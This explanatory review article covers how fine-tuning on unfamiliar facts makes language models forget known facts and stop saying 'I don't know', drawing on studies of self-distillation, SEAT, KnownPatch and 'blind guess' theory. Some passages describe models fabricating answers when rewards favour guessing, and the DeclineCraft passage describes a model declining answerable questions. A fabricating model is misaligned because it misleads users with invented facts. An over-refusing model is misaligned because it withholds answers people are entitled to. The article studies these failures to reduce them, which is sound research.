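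It is unclear how surprising text causes leakage. Learning it requires larger changes to the model, which might also affect the model's behaviour in other contexts. In PaLM 2, leakage rose with memorisation of the text, but in Gemma and Llama it did not. Sun and colleagues also found that discarding the largest 8% of the weight updates cut leakage in PaLM 2 by 96%, while the model still learned the text. They could not explain this either.

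The leakage looks more like interference than a general habit of guessing, because training makes one specific answer more likely, mostly on related questions. The measure of leakage can exaggerate the practical effect, though, because it is the ratio of the keyword's probability after training to its probability before. A word that goes from one in a million to one in ten thousand shows a hundredfold increase but will still hardly ever appear.

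### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the damage, it might be possible to prevent it without giving up the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to an earlier version of itself. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then continued training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities for each next token:

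total loss = loss on the training answers + *λ* × divergence from the copy

The weight *λ* sets how strongly the penalty counts, and they used a value of 1. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, and its accuracy on the held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak of 93%. Methods that restrict changes to the weights did much less to protect old facts:

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
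|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Shrinking all weights towards zero | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Larger penalty on weights that seem important for known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA (rank 64) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training the attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

The table shows the best setting found for each weight-based method. Stronger penalties protected more old facts only by blocking new ones. With a much stronger penalty on important weights, accuracy on held-out facts rose to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

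The memory model may explain the difference. Interference changes the scores of competing answers, and self-distillation limits those changes directly. A weight penalty limits the size of changes to the weights, but a change of the same size may leave one old fact unharmed and badly damage another whose key overlaps more. The researchers tested this by applying the self-distillation penalty to only 76 tokens at a time, about 0.05% of the model's vocabulary. Using the 76 tokens to which the frozen copy gave the highest probability kept the loss to about 3 points. Using 76 random tokens left it at about 10 points, no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

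However, self-distillation doesn't show that interference caused the damage. If the frozen copy still gave some probability to "I don't know", keeping the model close to that copy would also limit a growing habit of guessing.

Selective freezing, which means training only some of the weights, can reduce the damage in a different way, by limiting how many new facts the model learns. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, so little could interfere with the old ones. Updating only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as updating the whole model. Updating only parts of the feed-forward layers gave intermediate results. One version learned 24% of the new facts and scored 88.3% on the old ones, and another learned 9% and scored 91.8%. Like early stopping, freezing is no use for teaching a model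 new facts.

Both methods also worked on more ordinary training data. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, and tested it on 229 facts that it had known well. Accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. (A single question is worth about 0.4 points on a test of this size.)

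Chen and colleagues, who had fine-tuned models on medical questions, got less consistent results with a related method. They kept each model close to its original probabilities on unrelated Wikipedia text. Llama 3.1 8B then recovered nearly 8 of the 21 points it had lost on TriviaQA. Ordinary training on the same text lowered its score by another 11 points, so the recovery did not come from the extra text. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the method raised the score only from 23.3% to 23.7%, compared with 33.0% before fine-tuning. Much of the loss in these models came from changes in the form of their answers, so the method was applied to a different problem.

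### The wording of the question matters too

While Kaplan and colleagues kept the question the same and varied the names, Dang and colleagues varied the questions. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned the facts for 2,000 of them in additional pretraining, and the other 1,000 stayed unknown to it. The researchers used half of the known people for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing.

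One model, the baseline, trained only on questions about known people. Four others had the same training except that every question about one attribute, such as birth year, was about an unknown person. The results below are averages over the four attributes, calculated from the accuracies that the researchers report:

| Test questions | Baseline | With new facts about one attribute |
|---|---|---|
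| Same attribute, known people | 54.0% | 24.9% |
| The other three attributes, known people | 54.0% | 52.5% |
| Real-world facts | 19.9% | 16.4% |

Accuracy on the same attribute fell by more than half. The other attributes were nearly unaffected, but the model was still being trained on them for known people. It was not being trained on the real-world facts, and it lost over a sixth of its correct answers on those. Larger models showed the same pattern. Qwen 2.5 32B, trained for a single pass, lost 74% of its accuracy on the same attribute, about 3% on the others and 10% on real-world facts.

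The damage depends less on the number of new facts than on whether the model also sees known facts of the same type. Dang and colleagues replaced 5% to 100% of the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people. When they kept the remaining known questions, accuracy fell slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unknown people made up most of the set. When they removed the known questions, even a few unknown ones caused severe damage. Removing questions also gave the model less practice on that attribute, which may explain part of the difference.

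They looked for the cause in the attention layers. When the model begins to state a fact about a person, these layers normally draw heavily on the person's name. Training on unknown people weakened this attention, and it weakened faster when the training data included no known people. Training on a known person rewards the model for using the name, because the name leads to an answer the model has already stored. An unknown person's name leads to no stored answer at first, so if an attribute appears only with unknown people, nothing in the training rewards looking up the answer from the name, and the model may come to rely on the rest of the question.

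Weaker attention to names is probably not the whole explanation. When the researchers penalised changes to the output of the attention layers, the model kept more of its accuracy on the same attribute and on real-world facts. Yet its attention to names on the real-world facts fell further than without the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues also saw the full amount of forgetting with the attention weights frozen. Attention patterns could still have changed in that experiment, because attention layers work on the output of the feed-forward layers below them.

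The timing is also hard to explain by interference from stored facts. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, a single pass through the data cut accuracy on the same attribute by about half, yet even after three passes the model could answer only about half of the training questions about unknown people. It lost old facts faster than it learned new ones. A quickly learned way of answering that relies too little on the name would explain this more easily.

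Another experiment tested whether damage spreads through the meaning of a question or its wording. The model learned to answer reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether a person's birth year was an odd number. Dang and colleagues then tested it with different versions of the questions about known people:

| Test question | Example | Words in common | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
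| Same question | Whether the birth year is an odd number | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | A slightly shorter version | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | Whether the birth year is an even number | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | Whether the year of birth falls in the category of odd values | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | How many years separate two people's births | 52% | 5.9% |

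(The overlaps and drops are averages over 12 kinds of reasoning question, and the examples are paraphrases from one of them.) The drop was by far the largest for questions that shared most of their words with the training text, and a difference in meaning had little effect. Word overlap also explains why training on reasoning questions about unknown people did more harm to simple factual questions than to other kinds of reasoning question, since the simple questions shared more words with the training text.

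Interference could explain the findings about both names and wording if it depends on how the model represents the whole prompt, not only the name. But the findings are also consistent with a limited habit of guessing, in which familiar wording prompts an answer of the right type without a proper check of the name.

The way the damage can be repaired also suggests that it affects something shared between facts. In a method called KnownPatch, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions about unknown people, covering all four attributes, and saved a small number of questions about known people for the end. When these made up 20% of the data, the model came close to the baseline on the invented people and slightly exceeded it on real-world facts. Mixing the same questions in throughout training worked less well, and even 5% at the end was better.

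KnownPatch also restored much of the lost accuracy on attributes that the final questions did not cover, and the trait account predicts this kind of recovery. But the attributes seem to share a procedure for looking up facts from names, and restoring that procedure doesn't necessarily make the model more willing to abstain.

### Could the model still have become more willing to guess?

The experiments with city-like names and with invented people both measured accuracy on facts the model already knew, so they could not detect whether it had become more likely to guess. A model that had stopped abstaining would still say that Milan is in Italy, and the change would show up only on questions it couldn't answer. The model trained on random identifiers kept its old facts, but it might have started guessing about villages it had never heard of.

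A guessing habit triggered by a cue could also explain the difference between names and identifiers. A model trained on identifiers could learn to name some country whenever it sees "Loc_" followed by random characters, which would never affect a question about Milan. A model trained on names like Bergadena could learn to name a country for anything that looks like a city, without properly checking what it knows, and so get Milan wrong. The more the invented names resembled real ones, the more often this habit would apply to real cities, so it would produce the same steady increase in losses as interference does. This explanation is inferred from the experiment's design and has not been established. Kaplan and colleagues say only that their result is hard to reconcile with a "purely behavioral account", and they note that the three explanations could all be partly true.

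The wrong answers could help separate the two explanations. If interference is responsible, the model should tend to put Milan in the countries it learned for the invented names most similar to "Milan", whereas a habit of giving any plausible country should produce errors with no such connection. A further test would let the model abstain and ask it about new places it has no information on, some with city-like names and some with identifiers. If the model trained on identifiers abstained less often on both kinds, it would have learned a general habit of guessing without losing any old facts.

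Later papers do not settle this question, but two of them measure abstention. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examines reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for an answer it made up. After training had reinforced such an answer, models were less likely to choose an option to abstain. They also kept invented answers from early in training while picking up new ones.

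Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, cite the work on city-like names as evidence that unknown facts in fine-tuning cause hallucinations (any false claims). They also argue that such training encourages guessing. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 general prompts and responses, then asked it for biographies of 500 people. It declined four times, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims in its answers. They then rewrote the training responses to remove claims the original model could not consistently recall. The model trained on the rewritten responses declined 252 times, and Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims.

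This does not prove that the unknown facts caused the guessing. The procedure could replace a response with a refusal if too little of it was left after the rewriting, so these example refusals may also have taught the model to abstain. Another method that Becker and colleagues tested only removed claims to which the original model gave a low probability. It raised the share of supported claims to 45.1%, but the model declined to answer just three times.

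## Does the model also stop saying "I don't know"?

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from saying "I don't know". After learning a few hundred invented facts, models that used to admit ignorance almost always made up an answer instead. The cause may have little to do with the facts being new, though. Abstention also collapsed in a model trained mostly on answers it already gave consistently, and in another trained only on news articles. ("Hallucination" in this section means inventing an unknown fact, not losing a known one.)

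### From abstaining to inventing

In *Don't Make It Up*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three sets of questions and answers. They used versions that developers had already trained to follow instructions and admit ignorance.

| Training set | Subject | Question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PISTOL | 20 invented contracts between companies | 400 |
| TOFU | 200 invented authors | 4,000 |
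| RWD | News from after the models' training data ended | Not reported |

Before fine-tuning, the models abstained on questions like these. When the researchers asked what role Rosen Zhelyazkov took on in January 2025, for example, the original model replied that it could find no information. (Zhelyazkov became prime minister of Bulgaria.)

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models about things the training had not covered. Some questions were about other invented contracts or people, and 187 were about made-up concepts, such as the lifespan of a creature from "RYFUNOP". One question asked for the delivery address in a contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd. The original Llama model said it had no access to the contract and asked for more details. After full fine-tuning on different contracts, it answered "953 Aupudl Street". It also gave the warranty period as "5" years.

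The made-up answers have the same form as the training answers, where a typical address is "941 Tncnje Way". A Llama model trained on contracts was asked when a fictional author had first felt drawn to writing, and it answered "16". It had apparently learned to reply with only a number or name.

Twenty people judged whether the replies admitted ignorance. A reply scored 1 if it clearly did so and also referred to the content of the question, and 0 otherwise. After full fine-tuning, the average score was 0.000 on all three datasets. With LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters, the average never exceeded 0.152, so it gave little protection. A bare "I don't know" could score 0 under this rule, but the published examples from the fully fine-tuned models are made-up answers.

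A training set of 400 examples is small compared with the 6,142 that Gekhman and colleagues used to study factual forgetting, but it is more than a handful. We can't tell from the human scores how few examples would be enough, because the 400 contract questions had already reduced the score to zero.

An earlier version of the paper used an automatic score that compares each reply with typical admissions of ignorance. A score of about 0.65 is effectively perfect, and a score below 0.5 usually means the model did not abstain. On the made-up concepts, Llama scored 0.293 after training on the 400 contract questions and 0.324 after training on the 4,000 author questions. Its score was no lower after training on ten times as many examples, as the trait account predicts, but Qwen scored lower after the larger set (0.312, compared with 0.466). The two sets also differ in subject and style, so this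 is only a rough comparison.

### Frozen weights and changed names

Shen and colleagues developed a training method, SEAT, that teaches the new facts while preserving abstention. It has two parts. The first is to freeze most of the weights, chosen at random. In a test of freezing alone, the researchers froze 90% of them. Each training step is then

*θ*(new) = *θ* − *η* (*m* ⊙ *g*).

Here *θ* is the list of all the weights, *η* is the learning rate, and *g* is the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change ordinary training would make to each weight. The mask *m* has a 1 for every weight that may change and a 0 for every frozen one, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries.

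The second part uses copies of the training examples with the names changed. If a training question asks for the address of Wnzatj SAS in its contract with Jzrcws SA, the copy asks the same thing about two other made-up companies. The original model would abstain on the copy, so SEAT penalises the new model for moving away from the original model's probabilities there:

total loss = loss on the training answers + *γ* × divergence from the original model on the copies

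The researchers set the weight *γ* to 1. The penalty resembles the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts, but they applied theirs to the training examples, while SEAT applies it to questions that differ from those examples only in their names. The model therefore has to answer one question and abstain on another that is otherwise worded the same, so it can't rely on the wording alone.

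Shen and colleagues also tested each part separately. The human scores below come from the revised paper. The automatic scores come from the earlier version, for Llama trained on contracts:

| Training method | Human score | Automatic score, made-up concepts | Automatic score, invented authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000 | 0.293 | 0.397 |
| Most weights frozen, names unchanged | 0.806 | 0.562 | 0.421 |
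| Penalty on renamed copies, all weights trained | 0.630 | 0.504 | 0.324 |
| Both | 0.954 | 0.620 | 0.603 |

They intended the freezing to limit a broad drift in the model's internal activations that they had observed after ordinary fine-tuning. They intended the penalty to stop local spillover, in which learning about one company makes the model answer questions about similar ones. Each part alone restored much of the lost abstention, and the combination did best, which suggests that both processes contribute. But their effects overlap. Their separate human scores add up to 1.436, so if both were tested on the same questions, either part alone would have been enough for at least 44% of them.

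The penalty alone raised the automatic score on made-up concepts but not on invented authors, possibly because the company names and the made-up concepts are both strings of nonsense letters, while the invented authors have ordinary names, such as Jaime Vasquez. Caution learned on nonsense names may have carried over only to other nonsense names, which would fit the per-fact account better than the trait account.

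Freezing may help because it makes training gentler. If 90% of the weights are frozen at random, the gradient keeps about √0.1, or 32%, of its full length. Shen and colleagues doubled the learning rate for Llama and tripled it for Qwen when they froze weights, so each step would be about 63% of its usual length for Llama and 95% for Qwen. After training on contracts, freezing nearly doubled Llama's automatic score on made-up concepts, but it raised Qwen's only from 0.466 to 0.484. We would expect this difference if the size of the changes matters more than the number of weights that change.

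SEAT protected abstention without making the model refuse everything. Llama's score on TriviaQA, the general-knowledge quiz, rose from 51.0% to 57.6%, and most of its other test scores barely moved. The human score of 0.954 may be slightly too high. The judges accepted one reply as an admission of ignorance even though the model explained how companies usually choose a shipping method and never said that it didn't know the contract.

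### Was it the new facts or the constant answering?

In Shen and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning runs, every training example is a question with an answer, and none shows the model abstaining. The model might therefore have learned only that short questions get short answers. To test this, researchers could fine-tune another copy of the model on facts it already knows, in the same format and for the same length of time. If that copy also stopped abstaining, the new facts would not be the cause. Shen and colleagues did not run this control.

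A later experiment with a different purpose comes close to testing this. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) wanted models to give a less precise answer, such as a year instead of an exact date, when they were unsure of the details. They asked each model 20 times when and where well-known people were born or died. The training answer was the most precise one that at least 16 of the 20 replies supported. If the replies disagreed too much, the training answer was "I don't know".

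Most of the training answers were therefore ones the model already gave consistently, although not all were true. For example, Gemma 4 31B, Google's open model, gave the chemist Harold Urey's birth year as 1898 all 20 times, but he was born in 1893. The training data also included a few dozen answers of other kinds that the model could pick out from a list.

Ellinger and Groh then tested Gemma on four kinds of question that were not in the training data: who wrote a work, who someone is married to, who owns something and which label represents a musician.

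| Gemma's replies | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25.4% | 36.2% |
| Wrong | 23.7% | 61.0% |
| Abstained | 50.9% | 2.8% |

After fine-tuning, Gemma gave about 3.5 more wrong answers for each extra correct one. The researchers also compared its replies to each question before and after fine-tuning, ranking a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. The original Gemma's reply ranked higher on 1,103 questions. On 916 of these (83%), the original had abstained and the fine-tuned model answered wrongly.

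The three smaller models in the study rarely abstained to begin with, and fine-tuning made them slightly more cautious:

| Model | "I don't know" among training answers | Abstention before | Abstention after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 21.4% | 0.4% | 13.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 19.7% | 0.04% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9.4% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.4% | 50.9% | 2.8% |

The training percentages are shares of the number of training answers, though abstentions were given half the weight of other answers during training. The larger the share of "I don't know" in a model's fine-tuning data, the more often the model abstained afterward, regardless of how often it had abstained before. Fine-tuning seems to reset a general habit of abstaining, and the change extended to kinds of question that the training did not cover. The pattern is suggestive at most, because there are only four models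 and they also differ in size and pretraining.

The experiment falls slightly short of being the missing control because Ellinger and Groh also taught the models to give a broad answer when they were unsure of a precise one, which could itself discourage abstention. They suggest that accepting an answer with 16 votes out of 20 may have encouraged Gemma to answer despite some disagreement among its replies. In another run, they trained the smallest model on its own ordinary answers, with no abstentions. That would have been a much better control with Gemma, since the smallest model rarely abstained even before this training.

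Training on text with no question-answer pairs can also make a model much less likely to say "I don't know." Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, taught 150 facts about 15 fictional natural disasters of the 2030s to Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one version only on 90 synthetic news articles, about 101,000 words in all. They then asked this version and the original model about events absent from the training data, and about details that no article gave, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. The original model abstained on 82.9% of these questions, and the version trained on articles abstained on 1.4%.

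A habit learned from short questions and answers can't explain that result. New facts alone can't easily explain the result with Gemma either, since it had mostly trained on its own answers. Both training sets contain statements of fact and almost no admissions of ignorance. A model might learn from either to make confident statements about whatever comes up, which would be a broader habit than one tied to a question format.

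However, abstention might also be fragile in general. Developers usually teach it after pretraining, and many kinds of further training might weaken it, along with other behaviors taught at that stage. Comparing against models fine-tuned on text that makes few factual claims, such as fiction or computer code, would help separate these explanations.

Whatever the cause, the ability to abstain seems to survive in some form. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes a model that began to invent answers after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Its activations still distinguished what it knew from what it did not, and a few steps of further training restored its honesty. This quick recovery suggests that the fine-tuning had suppressed abstention without erasing whatever supports it. The recovery would be better evidence for the trait account if the model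 had also become cautious again on subjects left out of the further training.

Abstention can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. A model that seems to have stopped abstaining might therefore still abstain with a different prompt, and abstention in a test might not carry over to ordinary use.

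### What it costs to keep abstention

If training without abstentions causes the problem, adding some examples of abstaining should reduce it. Zheng and colleagues tried this in a second stage of training, after training the model on the news articles. They used direct preference optimisation, which gives the model two replies to a question and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The better reply was the correct answer for questions about the new facts and an abstention for unanswerable questions, where the worse reply was an invented answer.

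As Zheng and colleagues increased the share of unanswerable questions in the data from 10% to 50%, abstention rose by nearly 53% and accuracy on the new facts fell by 6.2%. They do not say whether these are percentages or percentage points. The abstention figure is probably in points, because every abstention rate they report for the 150-fact experiments is consistent with a test of 70 questions, and 37 out of 70 is 52.9%. The distinction matters less for accuracy, because the model answered about 82% of the questions correctly in a similar run, and 6.2% of that would be about 5 points.

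Learning to abstain lowered accuracy much more in another setting. *DeclineCraft* (2026) is a benchmark for models that receive retrieved documents along with each question. Training one 3-billion-parameter model to answer only from the documents and otherwise abstain raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The model often declined questions that other models answered correctly. The line between what to answer and what to decline was easier to teach in Zheng and colleagues' study, since their model had just trained on the events it was supposed to answer questions about.

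The number of new facts seems to matter less than the abstention examples. When Zheng and colleagues used only data about the fictional events, including many abstention examples, the model abstained on 70.0% of the unanswerable questions after learning 150 facts, compared with 82.9% for the original model. After learning 1,536 facts, it abstained on 83.7%, compared with 81.0% for the original. The larger training set had ten times as many facts but also many more abstention examples.

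The schedule can matter as much as the amount. Zheng and colleagues also combined their examples with TULU 3, a general collection of preferred and rejected replies. When training alternated between the two sources at every step, the model answered 89.5% of the questions about the new facts correctly but abstained on only 2.9% of the unanswerable ones. When training alternated every 100 steps, the model answered 77.9% correctly and abstained on 82.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that mixing at every step dilutes the abstention examples, but did not test this.

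The recovery may also be narrower than it appears from these percentages, because the training and the test used the same two kinds of unanswerable question, about unknown events and about missing details. Becker and colleagues have some evidence of a wider effect. The model they trained on responses rewritten to fit its knowledge also refused substantially more of the unanswerable questions in UnknownBench, a separate test that includes questions with false premises and about things that do not exist.

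## What does a model learn to do when it does not know, and does the lesson carry over?

Fine-tuning can teach a model a general response to questions it can't answer. It learns to guess if the unfamiliar questions in its training data come with definite answers, and to abstain if they come with "I don't know". The habit of abstaining carries over to new subjects fairly easily, but the ability to tell when to abstain carries over less well. A model that has learned to abstain in one subject may therefore refuse many questions it could have answered in another.

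### Why true answers can teach a model to guess

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up even if every training answer is true. In his example, reported by the news site The Decoder, one training question asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the answer is "Sci-Fi". The model already learned this fact in pretraining, so the example teaches it to say what it knows. Another question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the answer, "Solo", was not in the pretraining text, the example teaches the model to answer without knowing. Schulman called this kind of training behaviour cloning because the model copies the writer of the answers, who may know things the model doesn't.

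Yoav Goldberg (2023) expanded on the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know may just memorise it, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. If it generalises instead, it learns to make up answers. The same problem arises when developers train a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model learns to make up answers when only the larger model knows the facts, and perhaps to abstain on questions that it could answer but the larger model couldn't.

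The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* gives a version in terms of probability. Let *h* be information that the writer has and the model lacks. The model can at best match the overall distribution of the writer's answers *x*:

*P*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *h*) *P*(*h*), summed over all possible *h*.

Drawing an answer from this distribution is the same as picking a value of *h* at random, weighted by its probability, and then answering as if one had observed it. A model that imitates a biographer perfectly but has never heard of Ilse Vantorre would pick a plausible birthplace and state it as firmly as the biographer would. It would hardly ever say "I don't know", because the biographer had no reason to.

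One reader of Goldberg's post objected that if training updates all the weights, it might just add "Solo" to the model's knowledge, much as pretraining would. Gekhman and colleagues' later results partly answer this, since their model learned unknown facts slowly and so couldn't reproduce them for much of its training. Another reader pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, supervised fine-tuning had reduced made-up content compared with the pretrained model. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't have to make a model less truthful overall, so testing Goldberg's argument required an experiment that varied only the answers to unfamiliar questions.

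### One blind guess for unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, provided that test. They start from the observation that pretraining gives a model useful associations for familiar training examples but few for unfamiliar ones. The model can still reduce its loss on the unfamiliar examples by learning what their answers tend to look like. The best it can do without using the question is a single distribution over answers:

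*P*(unf) = the distribution *P* that minimises Σ *L*(*P*, *sᵢ*), summed over the unfamiliar examples.

Here *L* is the loss and *sᵢ* is the training signal for example *i*. The signal is a target answer in supervised fine-tuning and a reward function in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues call *P*(unf) a "blind guess". They hypothesize that the model learns this guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

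In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target answer. The blind guess therefore gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. Suppose half of these examples have the answer B and half have C. A model that gives B and C a probability of 50% each has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Giving A, B, C and D 25% each would double the loss to ln 4, or 1.39.

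Kang and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%, and made half of each training set unfamiliar. In one set, the answers to all the questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C.

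On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C, whatever the right answer was. The two models differed only in the answers to their unfamiliar training examples, so those answers must have determined what each model predicted when it did not know.

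### The same number of "I don't know" answers, in different places

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce an answer itself. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then labelled the training questions in three ways:

| Training labels | Replies to unfamiliar test questions |
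|---|---|
| True answers to all questions | Increasingly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen without regard to familiarity | A mixture of answers and "I don't know", much as for familiar questions |

The last row is the important control. Both models trained on some "I don't know" labels practiced saying it equally often, but only the one whose labels followed familiarity learned to abstain selectively. To do this on new questions, it must already have had some way to distinguish the familiar from the unfamiliar, which training could link to saying "I don't know."

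This suggests that the model learned a general policy triggered by an internal sense of familiarity. The policy resembles a trait because a few training labels change the response to many questions. But whether it is triggered depends on what the model has stored about each question, as the per-fact account says. Ellinger and Groh found that models abstained more often when more of their training answers were "I don't know", so the number of such answers may set how often a model abstains. The control adds that which training questions have those answers affects which questions the model abstains on.

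The blind guess also fits the made-up replies in Shen and colleagues' experiments, where models that had stopped abstaining answered in the style of their training data. It explains less about factual forgetting, since a fallback for unfamiliar questions should not change the answers to familiar ones.

However, Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same source as the training questions, so they did not show that the policy carries over to new subjects. The model might also have learned to recognise unfamiliar questions partly from their wording, since a question full of rare names, for instance, is more likely to be unfamiliar.

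### What the reward makes worthwhile

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is the response with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0.

A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is

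0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75.

If a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3. A model that also loses 3 points for abstaining should always guess, because any chance of being right makes the expected reward better than −3. If abstaining loses no points, a blind guess is worse than abstaining, and guessing is better only if *p* is more than 60%.

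The models behaved as these sums predict. As questions became less familiar, the models guessed more often when abstaining carried the −3 penalty and abstained more often when it carried none. The same happened on TriviaQA, where a blind guess is almost never right. The expected reward for a blind guess there is close to −3, but still no lower than the reward for abstaining with the penalty.

Reinforcement learning can only encourage abstention if the model already abstains sometimes, as Goldberg had noted. Kang and colleagues therefore began with supervised training in which the model abstained on half of the MMLU questions and 40% of the TriviaQA questions. The reward then determined which questions the model continued to abstain on.

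Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, recommends this kind of scoring for language models in general. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, he says that ordinary post-training penalises "I don't know" as much as an error. He proposes +1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error scored −3, for example, guessing would have a higher expected score than expressing uncertainty only above 75% confidence.

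Developers often grade long texts with a reward model, a second language model that predicts how good a response is, and this model can have gaps in its knowledge too. When Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct, they also defaulted to a blind guess on unfamiliar answers. If all the unfamiliar answers in training had been correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones. Training a language model on these scores could then reward it for making things up.

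To prevent this, they trained a reward model to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The training responses came from Llama 2 7B, the same pretrained model the reward model was built from. Both models lacked the same knowledge, so Llama 2's claims about unfamiliar topics were mostly false and received low scores. A standard reward model was instead trained on GPT-3.5's responses, which included true claims that Llama 2 had no way to check.

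The researchers then used each reward model to train Llama 2 to write short biographies and plot summaries, and measured the share of true facts:

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, low scores for unfamiliar claims | 64% | 80% |

The last model wrote in less detail about more obscure subjects. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, it wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets, whereas the supervised model invented a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy.

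### Guessing from the type of question

When a model trained on many kinds of question doesn't know an answer, it can do better than a single fixed guess by giving a job when the question asks for a job and a city when it asks for a city. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, argue that fine-tuning on obscure facts teaches a model to rely on this shortcut, even if it saw all of those facts in pretraining.

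They analysed a language model with a single attention layer. When such a model answers a question about a person, the score of each possible answer *a* has two parts:

score(*a*) = *α* × *S*(*a*) + (1 − *α*) × *G*(*a*)

*S*(*a*) measures how strongly the model associates the answer with the person's name, and *G*(*a*) measures how strongly it associates the answer with that type of question. The attention weight *α* sets how much the name counts. Ghosal and colleagues proved that training on weakly stored facts can lower *α*, while training on well-stored facts counteracts this.

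Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model links a little-known chemist's name to "chemist" with a strength of 6, and links questions about jobs to "actor" with a strength of 2. If *α* is 0.5, "chemist" scores 3 and "actor" scores 1, so the model answers "chemist". If fine-tuning lowers *α* to 0.1, "chemist" scores 0.6 and "actor" scores 1.8, so the model answers "actor" even though the stored fact is unchanged. The model would still answer correctly for a famous chemist with a strength of 20, because "chemist" would score 2.0 against 1.8 for "actor".

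This combines features of both accounts. The change in *α* affects every question at once, as a trait would, but whether the model loses a particular fact depends on how strongly it stored that fact.

A simulation with artificial facts produced the pattern the theory predicts. All the facts had appeared in pretraining, some far more often than others. Models fine-tuned on the most common facts did about 10% better on new questions than models fine-tuned on the rarest. The gap shrank with longer pretraining, which gave the models more chances to store the rare facts well.

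Ghosal and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on real questions, comparing the better-known half of each training set with the lesser-known half. Models trained on the better-known half were about 7 points more accurate on MMLU, 6 on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions, another factual test. They also did as well as models trained on the whole set.

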